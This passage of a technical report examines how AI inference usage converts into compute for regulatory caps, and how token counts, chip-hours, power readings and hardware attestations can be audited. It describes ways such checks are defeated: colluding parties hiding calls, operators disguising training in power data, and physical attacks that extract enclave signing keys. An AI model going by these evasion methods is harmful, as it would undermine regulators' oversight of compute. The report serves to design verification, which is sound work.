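- 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP on a model with 3 billion active parameters (10⁹ × 2 × 3 × 10⁹);
- 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP on a model with 300 billion active parameters.

The same token budget can therefore allow a hundred times more compute on one model than on another. A token cap that covers several models does not correspond to a fixed amount of FLOP unless it weights each model's tokens by the model's size.

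PayPal's gateway, with its 200 billion tokens a day, shows how a large company's usage compares with the thresholds for training. Those tokens go to many different models, so any single size is a guess. At an assumed 100 billion active parameters, its daily total is

2 × 10¹¹ tokens × 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token = 4 × 10²² FLOP

At that rate, PayPal would need 2,500 days, or nearly seven years, to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, the reporting threshold in a now-revoked US executive order. It would reach the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in 250 days. Both thresholds apply to training, so the comparison has no legal consequence. PayPal's actual daily compute is probably lower, because its developers use coding agents, which rely heavily on caches. If nine tenths of the tokens came from a cache, the daily total would be closer to 4 × 10²¹ FLOP.

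### When the model's size is secret

PayPal's engineers could not do this calculation properly either, because the companies that make the leading closed models generally do not publish the models' sizes. To include OpenAI's GPT-4, Erdil had to take its design from a third party's report.

Prices give only a loose ceiling on compute per token. Erdil assumes that an H100 rents for $2 an hour and can sustain at most 70% of its peak rate, or about 1.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar in 16-bit formats. If a company charges $2.19 per million output tokens and isn't selling at a loss, each token can use at most 2.8 × 10¹² FLOP, and the model can have at most 1.4 trillion active parameters. DeepSeek charged this price for R1, a reasoning model with the same design as V3. R1 has 37 billion active parameters, so the ceiling is 37 times too high.

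A provider can convert tokens to compute itself, because it knows the model's design, the share of tokens that were cached and the number of guessed tokens that were rejected. It could then report each large customer's compute to a regulator in FLOP. This wouldn't entirely keep the model's design secret, because anyone who also had the customer's token counts could divide FLOP by tokens to get a good estimate of the model's size. The regulator would therefore have to keep the reports confidential.

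### Why dollar budgets drift

A dollar cap is subject to every uncertainty in the token count, plus uncertainty about price. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues cite an estimate that the cost of a unit of inference fell by 90% in 18 months, which would let an unchanged cap buy ten times as many tokens.

The cap may not allow ten times as much compute, because prices fall for several reasons. If a provider replaces a model with one half the size and halves the price, a dollar buys the same number of FLOP as before. If the provider moves the same model to an 8-bit format and lowers the price, the operations per token stay the same, so a dollar buys more of them. In Erdil's model, serving Llama 3 70B costs $0.51 per million tokens in 16-bit and $0.27 with 8-bit parameters. A lower profit margin also gives the customer more FLOP per dollar, without any technical change. An outsider who sees only the new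 price can't tell why it fell.

The speed each user receives also affects the price per token. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100* reports that a chip handles 74 tokens a second when each user must receive 50 tokens a second, and up to 1,376 in the most efficient set-up tested. At the lowest rental price listed, $1.17 an hour, a million tokens cost $4.38 at the faster speed per user and about $0.24 in the most efficient set-up. SemiAnalysis concludes in *DeepSeek Debrief 128 Days Later* that a provider can reach almost any price per token by changing how it serves a model.

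Sasidharan and colleagues explain that PayPal's administrators can edit the prices in its gateway. To convert last spring's recorded spending from dollars into tokens, an auditor would therefore need last spring's price table or, preferably, the token counts in the usage record.

### Estimating compute from rented chips

For customers who rent hardware, Heim and colleagues propose what they call compute accounting, which estimates a customer's compute from billing or hardware records. Their theoretical estimate uses facts that a cloud provider already has on file, plus one assumption:

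compute = number of chips × peak rate × time × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the peak rate that the chips actually achieve. Heim and colleagues say a customer would need around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilisation to reach 10²⁶ operations. Nvidia's usual 16-bit peak for the H100 is 989 TFLOP/s, or 989 trillion FLOP per second, and 90 days is 7.776 million seconds. The calculation is then

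60,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 7.776 × 10⁶ × 0.34 ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP

This is 60% more than they state. At this peak rate and utilisation, the same chips would pass 10²⁶ in 57 days. Their figure would be right for a peak of about 630 TFLOP/s. The error doesn't affect their argument, which depends only on the order of magnitude, but a cloud provider that relied on their figure and was legally required to report at 10²⁶ would report a month late. If the customer trained in an 8-bit format at the same utilisation, the total would be about 3.1 × 10²⁶.

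Setting utilisation to 100% in the formula gives a ceiling, which is 4.6 × 10²⁶ in this example. Heim and colleagues consider the ceiling useful by itself. It comes from billing records that customers can hardly alter, and it lets a regulator rule out every customer whose chips could not have reached a threshold.

An empirical estimate replaces the assumed utilisation with measurements. Chips have performance counters that record how many instructions they have executed. A cloud provider can also measure how fast data moves in and out of a chip's memory, how much the chips communicate, and how much power they draw. Power is the crudest of these measures because it doesn't rise in proportion to the work done. Counters can be very precise, but they include operations that a token count leaves out, such as rejected guesses, and may include some unrelated to the job. Heim and colleagues therefore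 treat even the empirical figure as an upper bound.

Measurement matters most for inference, where utilisation varies far more than in a large training run. To produce one token, a chip must read the model's parameters from memory, which takes much longer than the arithmetic. The chip can serve many users with a single read by producing a token for each of them at once. On Erdil's figures, an H100 must serve about 300 requests together before the arithmetic takes as long as the reading. With 30 requests, at least nine tenths of its arithmetic capacity is unused. In SemiAnalysis's fast service, R1 used well under 1% of the chip's peak 8-bit throughput. A cloud provider that assumed 34% utilisation would overstate the compute by a factor of more than 50.

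### One day at DeepSeek in three units

DeepSeek published enough about one day of its service in 2025 to compare tokens, spending and chip-hours. The Decoder reported that its models processed 608 billion input tokens, 56.3% of them from a cache, and generated 168 billion output tokens. They ran on an average of 226.75 servers with eight H800 chips each, which comes to 43,536 chip-hours over the day. The H800 is the version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, with the same arithmetic speed but slower connections. Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025) lists R1's prices as $0.14 per million cached input tokens, $0.55 per million other input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens. At those prices, DeepSeek would have earned $562,027 from the day's tokens.

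| Method | Estimated FLOP for the day |
|---|---|
| Tokens, without cached input | 3.2 × 10²² |
| Tokens, with cached input | 5.7 × 10²² |
| Dollars, if all spent on output | 1.9 × 10²² |
| Dollars, if all spent on uncached input | 7.6 × 10²² |
| Chip-hours at 34% of the 16-bit peak | 5.3 × 10²² |
| Chip-hours at 34% of the 8-bit peak | 1.1 × 10²³ |

The estimate without cached input is probably the closest, though it is somewhat low because it omits attention. The highest estimate is less than six times the lowest, so even crude conversions agree to within an order of magnitude when a model's design and prices are public. Secrecy about design and prices is a bigger obstacle than any of the technical corrections.

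The dollar rows, however, make the method look more accurate than it is. DeepSeek's actual revenue was lower, because its website and app were free, V3 cost less than R1, and it charged less at night. An estimate based only on actual revenue would have been too low by an unknown amount.

The chip-hour rows depend on DeepSeek running its chips efficiently. TNG Technology Consulting's *DeepSeek-R1T-Chimera* (2025) describes a 671-billion-parameter model that TNG, a German firm, built from R1 and V3, which are the same size. It handled 4.87 billion tokens a day on about 200 Nvidia H200 chips, or roughly a million tokens per chip-hour. DeepSeek processed almost 18 million per chip-hour. The two companies' chips have the same peak arithmetic rate, so the theoretical formula gives the same compute per chip-hour for both. If TNG's traffic involved little caching, its chips ran at about 2% of their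 16-bit peak.

| Unit | What the conversion needs | Accuracy | Who has the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Active parameters, cached share, context lengths | Within a small factor if these are known; a hundredfold range if the model's size is unknown | Model providers and gateways |
| Dollars | Everything tokens need, plus the prices on the day | Worse than tokens, and it worsens as prices change | Anyone who sees the bill |
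| Chip-hours | Chip type, number format, utilisation | Within a factor of two or so for large training runs; often more than ten out for inference | Cloud providers |

In an annex to its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) already accepts two ways to estimate training compute. The hardware-based approach uses the number of chips and how long they ran, while the architecture-based approach counts operations from the model's design. According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, estimates must be accurate to within 30%. A model provider could probably meet that standard for inference with its own records, but a customer or regulator who had only tokens, dollars or chip-hours usually could not.

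### Whether compute tracks risk

Even an exact count of FLOP would measure only the computation used, while regulators care about harm. The Commission uses training compute for lack of a better measure and calls it an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", as quoted in Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. Ansari reports a stronger criticism from the researcher Sara Hooker, who argues that the relationship between training compute and risk is not stable and that more compute does not always mean more risk.

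For inference, Heim and colleagues claim only that the amount of compute indicates how many copies of a model are running and how fast they work. That matters for risk only if the model is capable enough to do damage. A small translation model used by millions of people could consume more compute than a single dangerous project on a frontier model.

In AISI's cybersecurity tests, the best models usually needed 50 million tokens for a 14-hour task. At 100 billion active parameters with no caching, that is about 10¹⁹ FLOP, a ten-millionth of the 10²⁶ threshold. PayPal's daily traffic contains enough tokens for 4,000 such tasks. One serious attack would therefore not reach a cap that suits a large company, and lowering the cap enough to prevent the attack would interrupt ordinary programmers every day.

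High consumption can also be a sign of failure. Prucs and colleagues ran their 19 models on five sets of mathematics and science problems and found that 97% of the configurations spent more compute on wrong answers than on right ones, often because of looping. Some models with 1 to 8 billion parameters matched models of 30 billion or more by reasoning for longer, and still used less compute in total. An account's large FLOP total may therefore come from a weak model working on a problem it can't solve.

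Like a token cap, a cap in FLOP would loosen over time. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues cite estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of two to six each year. At that rate, after two years the cap would allow a level of performance that once took 4 to 36 times as much compute. Some of the most valuable uses, such as distillation (training one model on the outputs of another), need few tokens to begin with.

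## Checking token counts from outside the provider

Compute estimated from tokens is only as accurate as the token count, which usually comes from the provider even when a gateway records it. Researchers have proposed several ways to check these counts from outside. Nearly all of this work concerns billing, where a provider might charge for tokens it never generated. A regulator enforcing a cap would also have to check for tokens that a provider generated but didn't report.

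### What a customer can and cannot check

A customer who can see all the text can easily check a bill roughly by running the model's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, on the prompt and the reply, then multiplying the counts by the published prices. Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, compared bills with such estimates at ten commercial gateways that resell several companies' models, and found charges that differed from the announced prices.

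Customers never see most of the tokens that a reasoning model generates. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the usage record of one request to OpenAI's o4-mini. The model generated 2,950 output tokens, of which 2,624 were reasoning, or about eight for every answer token. The customer received only the other 326 but paid the same rate for all 2,950. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports higher ratios in four OpenAI models, from 25 to 46 reasoning tokens per answer token.

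One run of OpenAI's o3 model on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning, used 111 million tokens and cost $66,772. Wang and colleagues estimate that overstating the hidden part of the token count by 30% would have added more than $12,000 to the bill.

Providers have an incentive to hide a model's reasoning because it is long and messy, competitors could use it for distillation, and attackers could use it to find ways around the model's safeguards. Any realistic audit therefore has to work without publishing the reasoning.

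Even when customers can read the output, they can't verify the token count from the text alone, because a model can produce the same text with different tokens. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that answers "Damascus" in two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus". The provider could claim that the model produced "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus", and charge for four. The customer can run the tokenizer to get the usual split, but can't prove that the model used it for that answer.

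Artola Velasco and colleagues show that when a bill is the sum of a price for each token, this temptation disappears only if each token's price is proportional to its number of characters. Anyone with the text can count its characters, and there is only one correct count. But outsiders can't count the characters in hidden reasoning, and characters are a worse measure of compute than tokens, since the model does roughly the same work for a one-letter token as for a ten-letter one.

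A provider can also report an accurate count but make the model produce more tokens than it needs to. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found signs of this at 7 of 15 services. This padding cheats the customer, but it does not distort a measure of compute, because the chips did process the extra tokens.

### Committing to hidden tokens in advance

One way to audit hidden reasoning is to make the provider commit to it before anyone asks questions. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CoIn*, do this with hashes. A hash is a short code computed from a piece of data, and any change to the data changes the code. The method works as follows:

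1. The provider splits the hidden reasoning into blocks of, for example, 256 tokens.
2. It converts each token and each block into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents meaning, using a model that the auditor has chosen. A token's embedding joined to its block's embedding is the token's fingerprint.
3. It hashes every fingerprint, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until a single hash, the root, remains. This structure is a hash tree. The provider gives the root to the auditor.
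4. A customer who doubts the bill picks some blocks at random, 30% of them to begin with, and a tenth of the tokens in each.
5. The provider reveals the fingerprints of those tokens and the neighbouring hashes in the tree. The auditor recomputes the root from them, and a mismatch means that the provider changed something after committing.
6. Two small neural networks score whether the sampled tokens fit their block and whether the block bears on the final answer.
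7. If the scores are too low, the customer picks another block. If no check passes before the blocks run out, the auditor flags the provider.

Suppose the provider in the o4-mini example had billed for 4,000 reasoning tokens but committed only the real 2,624. About a third of random picks would land on a token that doesn't exist, so a few dozen picks would almost certainly expose the gap. A provider could fill the gap with invented tokens, which the relevance scores in step 6 are meant to catch.

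Sun and colleagues tested the method on reasoning by DeepSeek's R1 in medicine, programming, general questions and two sets of mathematics problems, with 1,000 held-out examples from each. They added several kinds of fabricated tokens, from random words to reasoning taken from other problems. The stronger version of the method detected up to 94.7% of cases when there were three fabricated tokens for every genuine one. It detected 40.1% when only a tenth of the tokens were fabricated, though Sun and colleagues point out that a provider also gains less from inflation this small.

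The scores can also be wrong about honest reasoning. Used alone, the network that compares blocks with answers misclassified about 12% of honest samples, and the one that compares tokens with blocks misclassified about 17%. An honest provider that fails the whole audit would have to disclose its reasoning to clear itself. These errors occur partly because some real reasoning has little to do with the final answer. This is a particular problem for compute accounting, because a regulator would want to count the irrelevant tokens too. A model stuck in a loop uses the chips as heavily as one that is making progress.

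CoIn also depends on the provider to build the tree and answer each challenge. With 256-token blocks, an honest provider revealed embeddings from 38% of its blocks on average. Sun and colleagues tried to rebuild the hidden text from what an auditor would see, and recovered the gist but not the wording.

### Predicting how long the reasoning was

Wang and colleagues, from the same research group, built PALACE to avoid needing the provider's help with every request. It estimates the number of hidden tokens from the prompt and the answer.

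The provider first releases a sample of prompts with the full reasoning and answers. The auditor uses the sample to train a small language model, of 1 to 3 billion parameters, to read a problem and its answer and estimate how many tokens the reasoning took. Training rewards each estimate by how close it comes:

reward = max(0, 1 − |estimate − true count| ÷ true count)

PALACE estimates token counts with a small model that has separate add-on modules for mathematics, programming, medicine and general questions. A classifier picks the module that suits the prompt. An estimate of 8,000 tokens scores 0.8 when the true count is 10,000. In an audit, PALACE widens its estimate into a range and flags a reported count that falls outside it. The auditor suspects the provider if many requests fail this check or if the reported total is far from the estimated total.

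The difficulty is that two similar questions can need very different amounts of reasoning. When Sun and colleagues tried simple neural networks in *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills*, fewer than 30% of the estimates came within 25% of the true count. PALACE does better. Wang and colleagues tested it on reasoning by R1 and a smaller model distilled from it. With a 1.5-billion-parameter estimator, the results were:

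| Subject | Estimates within 33% of the true count | Average error on one request | Error in the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 88% | 18% | 5% |
| Mathematics | 64% | 36% | 7% |
| Programming | 58% | 48% | 8% |
| Medicine | 60% | 34% | 17% |

Accuracy depends heavily on the estimator. The smallest one tested came within 33% on only about a third of programming problems, and its total for medicine was off by 56%.

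The last column is the most useful for a regulator because a usage budget limits a monthly total, and errors on single requests partly cancel out over many requests. An error of 5 to 17% is also small compared with the uncertainty in converting tokens into compute, which can reach a factor of ten. But the figures come from self-contained questions. PALACE's accuracy is unknown for coding agents, which may work for hours with tools and a long history.

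PALACE also requires the auditor to read prompts and answers, which a plain token count does not.

### Testing the counts for visible text

Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2025), in *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models*, address the "Damascus" problem, in which the text is visible but the provider may misreport how the model split it. Their auditor needs access to the model's next-token probabilities, the chances it gives to each possible next token. The audit runs in rounds:

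1. The auditor sends the provider a random prompt and receives a text and the tokens that supposedly make it up.
2. Using the model's probabilities, the auditor estimates how many tokens the model would use on average to write exactly that text. To do this, the auditor has the model write the text again several times, blocking any token that would depart from it, and takes a weighted average of the lengths.
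3. The auditor computes the excess, E = reported tokens − expected tokens.
4. The auditor updates a running score M, which starts at 1: new M = old M × (1 + λE).
5. If M passes 20, the auditor flags the provider. Otherwise the next round begins.

M behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with one dollar and repeatedly bets that the provider is dishonest. The constant λ is the size of the bet and must be small enough that M never becomes negative. If the provider is honest, E is zero on average, so the bets are fair and M has no tendency to grow (it is a martingale). The chance that M ever exceeds 20 and leads to a false accusation is then at most 5%, however long the audit lasts.

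If the provider adds tokens, M tends to grow exponentially. In the test on a small Llama model, λ was 0.07. At that value, a provider that adds two tokens per reply multiplies M by about 1.14 each round, and M passes 20 after about 23 rounds. Random variation makes the actual number of rounds larger.

The experiments used simulated providers, prompts drawn from 4,000 that people had sent to a public chatbot site, and models from the Llama, Gemma and Ministral families. The test detected dishonest providers within about 70 replies. It raised no false alarms in 150 audits of each honest provider.

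These guarantees are stronger than those of CoIn or PALACE, but they cover a narrower problem. The test works only if the auditor can see the text, so it can't check hidden reasoning unless the provider discloses it. It also requires access to the model, which providers of closed models would give only under legal pressure. Artola Velasco and colleagues suggest that such access is realistic, citing the European Union's AI Act, which lets authorities demand the source code of high-risk systems when other checks have failed. The test's sensitivity to one or two tokens per reply matters for billing but makes almost no difference to an estimate of compute.

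Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Token Inflation*, found that all three methods can accept inflated counts, because the audited provider supplies the evidence.

### When the customer also wants a low count

In ordinary billing, customers pay for every token the provider adds, so they have a reason to watch the count and complain. The audits rely on this incentive. A CoIn audit begins when a customer doubts a bill, and PALACE uses prompts and answers that the customer supplies.

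A legal cap on usage can give the provider a reason to undercount tokens instead of overcounting them, and remove the customer's reason to complain. Suppose the law lets a customer use a billion tokens a month, and the customer wants 1.5 billion at $10 per million. A provider that obeys the law sells a billion tokens for $10,000. If the provider serves all 1.5 billion but records only a billion, at $15 per million, it earns $15,000. The customer gets all the tokens it wanted and still pays $10 for every million it actually uses. An auditor who compared the bill with the usage record would find that they matched. A reporting threshold would create the same incentive.

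Billing by the token still gives some protection against under-recording. At a fixed public price, the provider loses revenue on every token it leaves unrecorded, so under-recording is only profitable if the provider can recover that revenue in another way. This is hard with a small customer who pays list prices but much easier with the largest customers, who are also the ones a compute cap would be most likely to affect. If they pay for reserved capacity by the minute, the provider's revenue need not depend on the token count at all.

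A provider might still report honestly because it fears penalties or a leak by an employee. But the regulator would lose the customer complaints that help keep ordinary bills accurate. It would also have to deal with counts that are too high as well as too low, since a provider could still charge customers far below the cap for tokens it invented.

### Catching counts that are too low

CoIn would miss under-reporting because its tree proves only that the listed tokens were there when the provider committed, not that the list is complete. If a provider generates 10,000 reasoning tokens and commits only the first 5,000, every token the auditor samples is still genuine and matches the root.

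The sequential test, as published, detects only excess tokens. When a provider reports too few, E is negative and M shrinks, so the provider looks more honest the more it leaves out. The auditor can easily fix this by running a second score that multiplies by 1 − λE instead, and raising both thresholds from 20 to 40 to keep the overall risk of a false alarm at 5%.

The repair would achieve little, though, because a provider can't under-report visible text by much. The reported tokens must still spell out the text, and models probably write most text in close to the fewest tokens possible. To hide a large amount of use, a provider would leave out reasoning tokens or whole requests.

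PALACE is the most promising of the three for detecting missing reasoning, because its range has a lower limit as well as an upper one. On a single request, a provider could understate the count by almost a third and stay within 33% of an accurate estimate. Over a month, a shortfall of a third would be noticeable because the error in the total is only 5 to 17%. But the provider supplies the sample that trains the estimator, and a customer who benefits from the low count has no reason to submit its prompts, so the regulator would need legal authority to collect them. PALACE also can't estimate anything for a request missing from the records.

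A regulator could instead open its own account, send requests and check the token counts the provider records. This would reveal a provider that undercounts for everyone, but not one that undercounts only for one favoured customer, unless the regulator's account looked like that customer's.

Missing requests call for a different kind of check, in which several parties keep records that should agree. Du, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Where Did My Tokens Go?*, designed one called TokenProv for requests that pass from a customer's agent software through a gateway to a provider. Each model call gets its own identifier. Whenever a call passes from one party to the next, both sign a record of the handoff and both keep a copy. After the provider has answered, it signs a receipt with the token counts and the charge. The auditor then requires that every call the provider accepted has exactly one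 receipt:

number of receipts for a call = 1 if a signed handoff to the provider exists, 0 otherwise

If a handoff has no receipt, someone left a call out of the bill. Du and colleagues designed this check to stop a gateway from charging twice for one call and omitting another, but it would work equally well against someone who trimmed a customer's usage to fit under a cap.

In tests, the auditor rejected all 1,600 falsified bills, including some with missing calls. A simpler scheme, which checked each signed record separately, accepted the first falsified bill in every trial. For each request of eight model calls, the extra work took 54 to 66 milliseconds while the request was running and left about 140 kilobytes of evidence. At 1,000 calls a second, the evidence would total roughly 1.5 terabytes a day.

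TokenProv is designed to accept stronger evidence of token counts than the provider's signature, such as attestation or a cryptographic proof of the inference. But in the main tests the provider only signed its own figures, and the proofs that Du and colleagues timed covered the arithmetic of the charge, not the inference. A provider could therefore sign a receipt for every call and still understate the reasoning tokens in each.

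Collusion is the other weakness. The auditor rejected all 500 attempts in which the gateway and the provider submitted evidence that contradicted a signed record kept by the agent software. It accepted all 500 in which the agent software and the gateway hid a call together and left no conflicting record, and all 500 in which all three parties submitted consistent records.

Under a cap, all three signatures could come from parties with a reason to collude, because the customer often runs both the agent software and the gateway, and the provider may also gain from a low count. For the check to work, someone who gains nothing from a low count would have to receive a copy of each handoff as the customer sends the request, before either company knows whether the month's total will pass the cap. The check would still miss any request that bypassed the system, because there would be no handoff to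 compare.

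## Checking usage records against logs, hardware and attestations

A request with no signed receipt still uses chip time and electricity. An auditor can therefore compare token counts from customers and model providers with records that other companies keep, such as a cloud provider's chip-hours and an electricity supplier's meter readings. These comparisons can expose gross under-reporting. To detect smaller amounts, the auditor needs evidence about how the chip time was used or about individual requests.

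### Comparing records that different companies hold

| Record | Who holds it | How long they usually keep it | Who could alter it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway log | Customer | As long as the customer chooses | The customer's administrators |
| Provider's usage ledger | Model provider | Billing totals for years, details of single requests often for much less | The provider |
| Invoice and payment | Provider, customer and bank | Several years, under tax and accounting rules | Provider and customer together, except for the bank's copy |
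| Chip-hours | Cloud provider | Several years for invoices, less for technical data | The cloud provider |
| Electricity use | Electricity supplier | Several years for bills | The supplier, or anyone who tampers with the meter |

An audit covering one month could go through these steps:

1. Match each request in a customer's gateway log to an entry in the provider's ledger, and compare the counts for each kind of token.
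2. Multiply the tokens by that month's prices, then compare the result with the invoice and the invoice with the payment.
3. Add up the tokens of all the provider's customers, plus its own use, and compare the total with what its chips could have processed.
4. Compare the chip-hours with the electricity that the building drew.

Even honestly kept records will differ slightly. One record may close the month at midnight UTC and another at midnight in California, and usage may not be fully counted when a reply is interrupted.

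The first two steps mainly detect edits made after usage is recorded. If the provider leaves reasoning tokens out of its count, a gateway like PayPal's copies the error into its own log. An invoice for reserved capacity may list minutes instead of tokens, and a customer and provider who collude on a false count can make the invoice match it.

Sasidharan and colleagues explain that PayPal logs every change to a model, price or budget in a record that administrators can add to but not rewrite. An auditor could use it to work out which cap applied on which day. But PayPal owns the database, so an outsider has to trust the company. To reduce that reliance, the customer and the provider could each send the regulator a hash of the day's log every night. Neither could then change an old entry undetected, although either could still leave a request out before computing the hash.

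Comparing the records is also a weaker check when one company holds several of them. Heim and colleagues point out that some leading AI firms manage their own data centres or have exclusive partnerships with a cloud provider. If a model provider owns its chips, the usage ledger and the chip-hours come from the same company, and the electricity bill may be the only outside record.

### The capacity check

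Suppose a provider runs 10,000 chips, each with a peak of 989 TFLOP/s, and serves a model that needs 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. In a day at full speed, the chips could perform

10,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 86,400 ≈ 8.5 × 10²³ FLOP

That is enough for 4.3 trillion tokens. At a more realistic 20% to 40% utilisation, the chips can process about 0.85 to 1.7 trillion. A report of 0.9 trillion falls inside this range and passes. But if the chips ran at 40%, they processed 1.7 trillion, and the report omits nearly half the use.

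How much a provider can hide depends only on the ratio between the lowest and highest plausible utilisation:

largest share that can go missing = 1 − (lowest utilisation ÷ highest utilisation)

If the auditor knows only that utilisation is between 20% and 40%, a provider could hide up to half of its usage. If the auditor could narrow utilisation to between 28.5% and 31.5%, the range would shrink to between 1.22 and 1.35 trillion tokens. The report of 0.9 trillion would then fail, and no provider could hide more than about 10% of its usage.

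Honest companies may run their chips at a wider range than 20% to 40% of peak. DeepSeek's published day of traffic works out at about 21% of its chips' 16-bit peak, leaving out cached tokens and attention. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) cites a DeepSeek figure of about 14,800 tokens a second for each eight-chip server that generates replies, which is 14% of the peak for a model of DeepSeek's size. TNG's chips seem to have run at about 2%. An auditor who insisted on at least 20% would accuse some honest companies.

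Measuring tokens per chip-hour directly is probably the best way to narrow the range. An inspector could watch the provider run its model on a few of its chips, using prompts, replies and rates of caching typical of its customers. The calculation would no longer depend on the peak rate or the model's size. Hourly records of which chips served customers, trained models or sat idle would also help, because a daily average hides quiet periods. The chips' performance counters could confirm the result if the auditor allows for draft tokens rejected during speculative decoding.

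Even a narrow range reveals little about one customer. A tenth of 1.3 trillion tokens a day is 130 billion, more than half of PayPal's entire traffic. A provider could also move tokens from one customer's account to another's without changing the total. The check therefore limits how much use a provider can hide overall, and it suits rules about very large amounts. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) applies the same reasoning to secret training runs, where the operator accounts for its chip-hours to show that too few remain for a violation.

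These checks all assume that the auditor knows how many chips there are. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests looking for undeclared chips through inspections, security cameras and records from the companies that supply data centres.

### What electricity meters can confirm

Electricity use can roughly confirm the number of chips. A server with eight H100 chips has a rated maximum of 10.2 kilowatts, but *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites tests in which training drew at most 8.4 kilowatts. The 1,250 servers in the example would therefore draw about 10.5 megawatts at their busiest, excluding cooling. If the building drew much more than that, excluding cooling, it would probably contain chips that the provider had left off its list.

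An auditor can't precisely estimate token counts from electricity readings, because requests differ in how much work they need. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) notes that nobody knows how much energy a request will use until the model stops generating. But the readings can help show what kind of work the chips were doing.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current while the chip sat idle, ran inference or trained a small model. A detector learned the pattern of the declared work (inference and idling) and flagged anything unlike it. It caught, typically within three seconds, all 188 episodes in which training alternated with inference, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

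A side result matters more for a usage budget, because it shows that the current distinguishes an idle chip from a busy one, at least on the one chip tested. When the detector had learned only the pattern of generating tokens, its alarm was on for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. A provider that under-reported inference therefore could not easily claim that its chips had been idle.

The method relies on recordings that contain only the declared work. The detector's alarm threshold came from 340 five-second stretches of such work. When 18 stretches of training were added to them, the detector raised no alarm for a training run that shared the chip with inference.

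A meter for the whole building is easier to install than one for every chip. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated a building meter that takes at least two readings a second. Large training runs alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, so their power use rises and falls regularly. From five minutes of readings, the method detected at least 96% of training runs that the operator had not tried to hide, with a 1% false-alarm rate. An operator could make the pattern less regular by varying the work in each step. At most 13% of runs disguised this way escaped detection over a full day, and in small tests they needed 93% to 267% more compute to train the model equally well.

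Both methods are meant to detect training that an operator has passed off as inference. Neither would detect inference beyond the declared amount, because it looks the same as the declared inference.

### Attestation from protected hardware

Some processors can run a program in a sealed area, known as a trusted execution environment, that the machine's owner can't read or change. When the program starts, the processor computes a hash of it and signs the hash with a key unique to that chip, producing an attestation. Anyone can check the signature against the chipmaker's certificates. In the AMD system that *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) describes, the company's main key signs a key for each processor family, and that key signs a certificate for each chip.

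A regulator could use attestation to protect the token counter itself. It would approve the counter's code, and the provider would run that code alongside the model in the sealed area. The chip would attest that the approved version was running, and the counter would sign its totals. The provider could then no longer edit the count, which would include hidden reasoning tokens, and the regulator wouldn't need to see any prompts.

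*Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reported that Microsoft's and Google's clouds already offered H100 chips with confidential computing. The H100 doesn't encrypt its memory or its direct links to other chips, but Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, encrypts both.

Attestation also adds little overhead if the provider sets it up well. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared the same eight-chip server with protection on and off. Inference slowed by about 1% to 3% with well-configured software, and by 30% to 40% with some standard settings. Training slowed by 10% to 13%. Asad and Grunseid both work for Confidential.ai, and they measured speed but did not test whether the protection works.

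Protected mode disables the usual tools for profiling a chip's work, in case they leak secrets. A provider that adopts attestation may therefore find it harder to give auditors the utilisation figures that would narrow the capacity check. Power meters would still work, since Asad and Grunseid found that protection did not raise energy use.

The main weakness of attestation is physical access. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes TEE.fail, an attack that defeats the latest protections from all three main chipmakers. The attacker must control the operating system and place a cheap device between a memory chip and its slot, which takes about three minutes. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), such attacks can extract the signing key from some Intel systems, which lets the attacker forge attestations. On one generation of AMD processors, researchers extracted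 the secret behind the keys using only software.

Such attacks are a bigger problem for a regulator than for an ordinary customer, who can rely on the cloud provider's guards to keep strangers away from the machines. *TEE Anchor* builds on that trust by having a reputable organisation vouch that a machine is its own. But a regulator may distrust that organisation, whose staff can open the servers at any time, so the regulator would also need seals, cameras or inspectors.

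Attestation also covers only the machines that use it. A provider could attest 9,000 of its chips and serve unrecorded requests on the other 1,000, so the regulator would still need a reliable count of chips.

### Re-running a sample of requests

An auditor with a copy of the model can test whether it really produced the tokens in the log. Simply repeating a request isn't enough, because tiny rounding differences between runs can change the text. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, cite a test in which 1,000 identical requests produced 80 different replies, even though the model always chose its top-ranked token. Their own method tolerates these differences:

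1. The provider keeps the prompt, every generated token and the random seed it used to choose among likely tokens.
2. The auditor's copy of the model reads the whole sequence in one pass. At each position it gives every possible token a score, which combines the model's preference with random noise from the seed. The model should have chosen the token with the highest score.
3. The auditor computes the gap at each position: gap = highest score − score of the recorded token. If the recorded token is the one the model should have chosen, the gap is zero.
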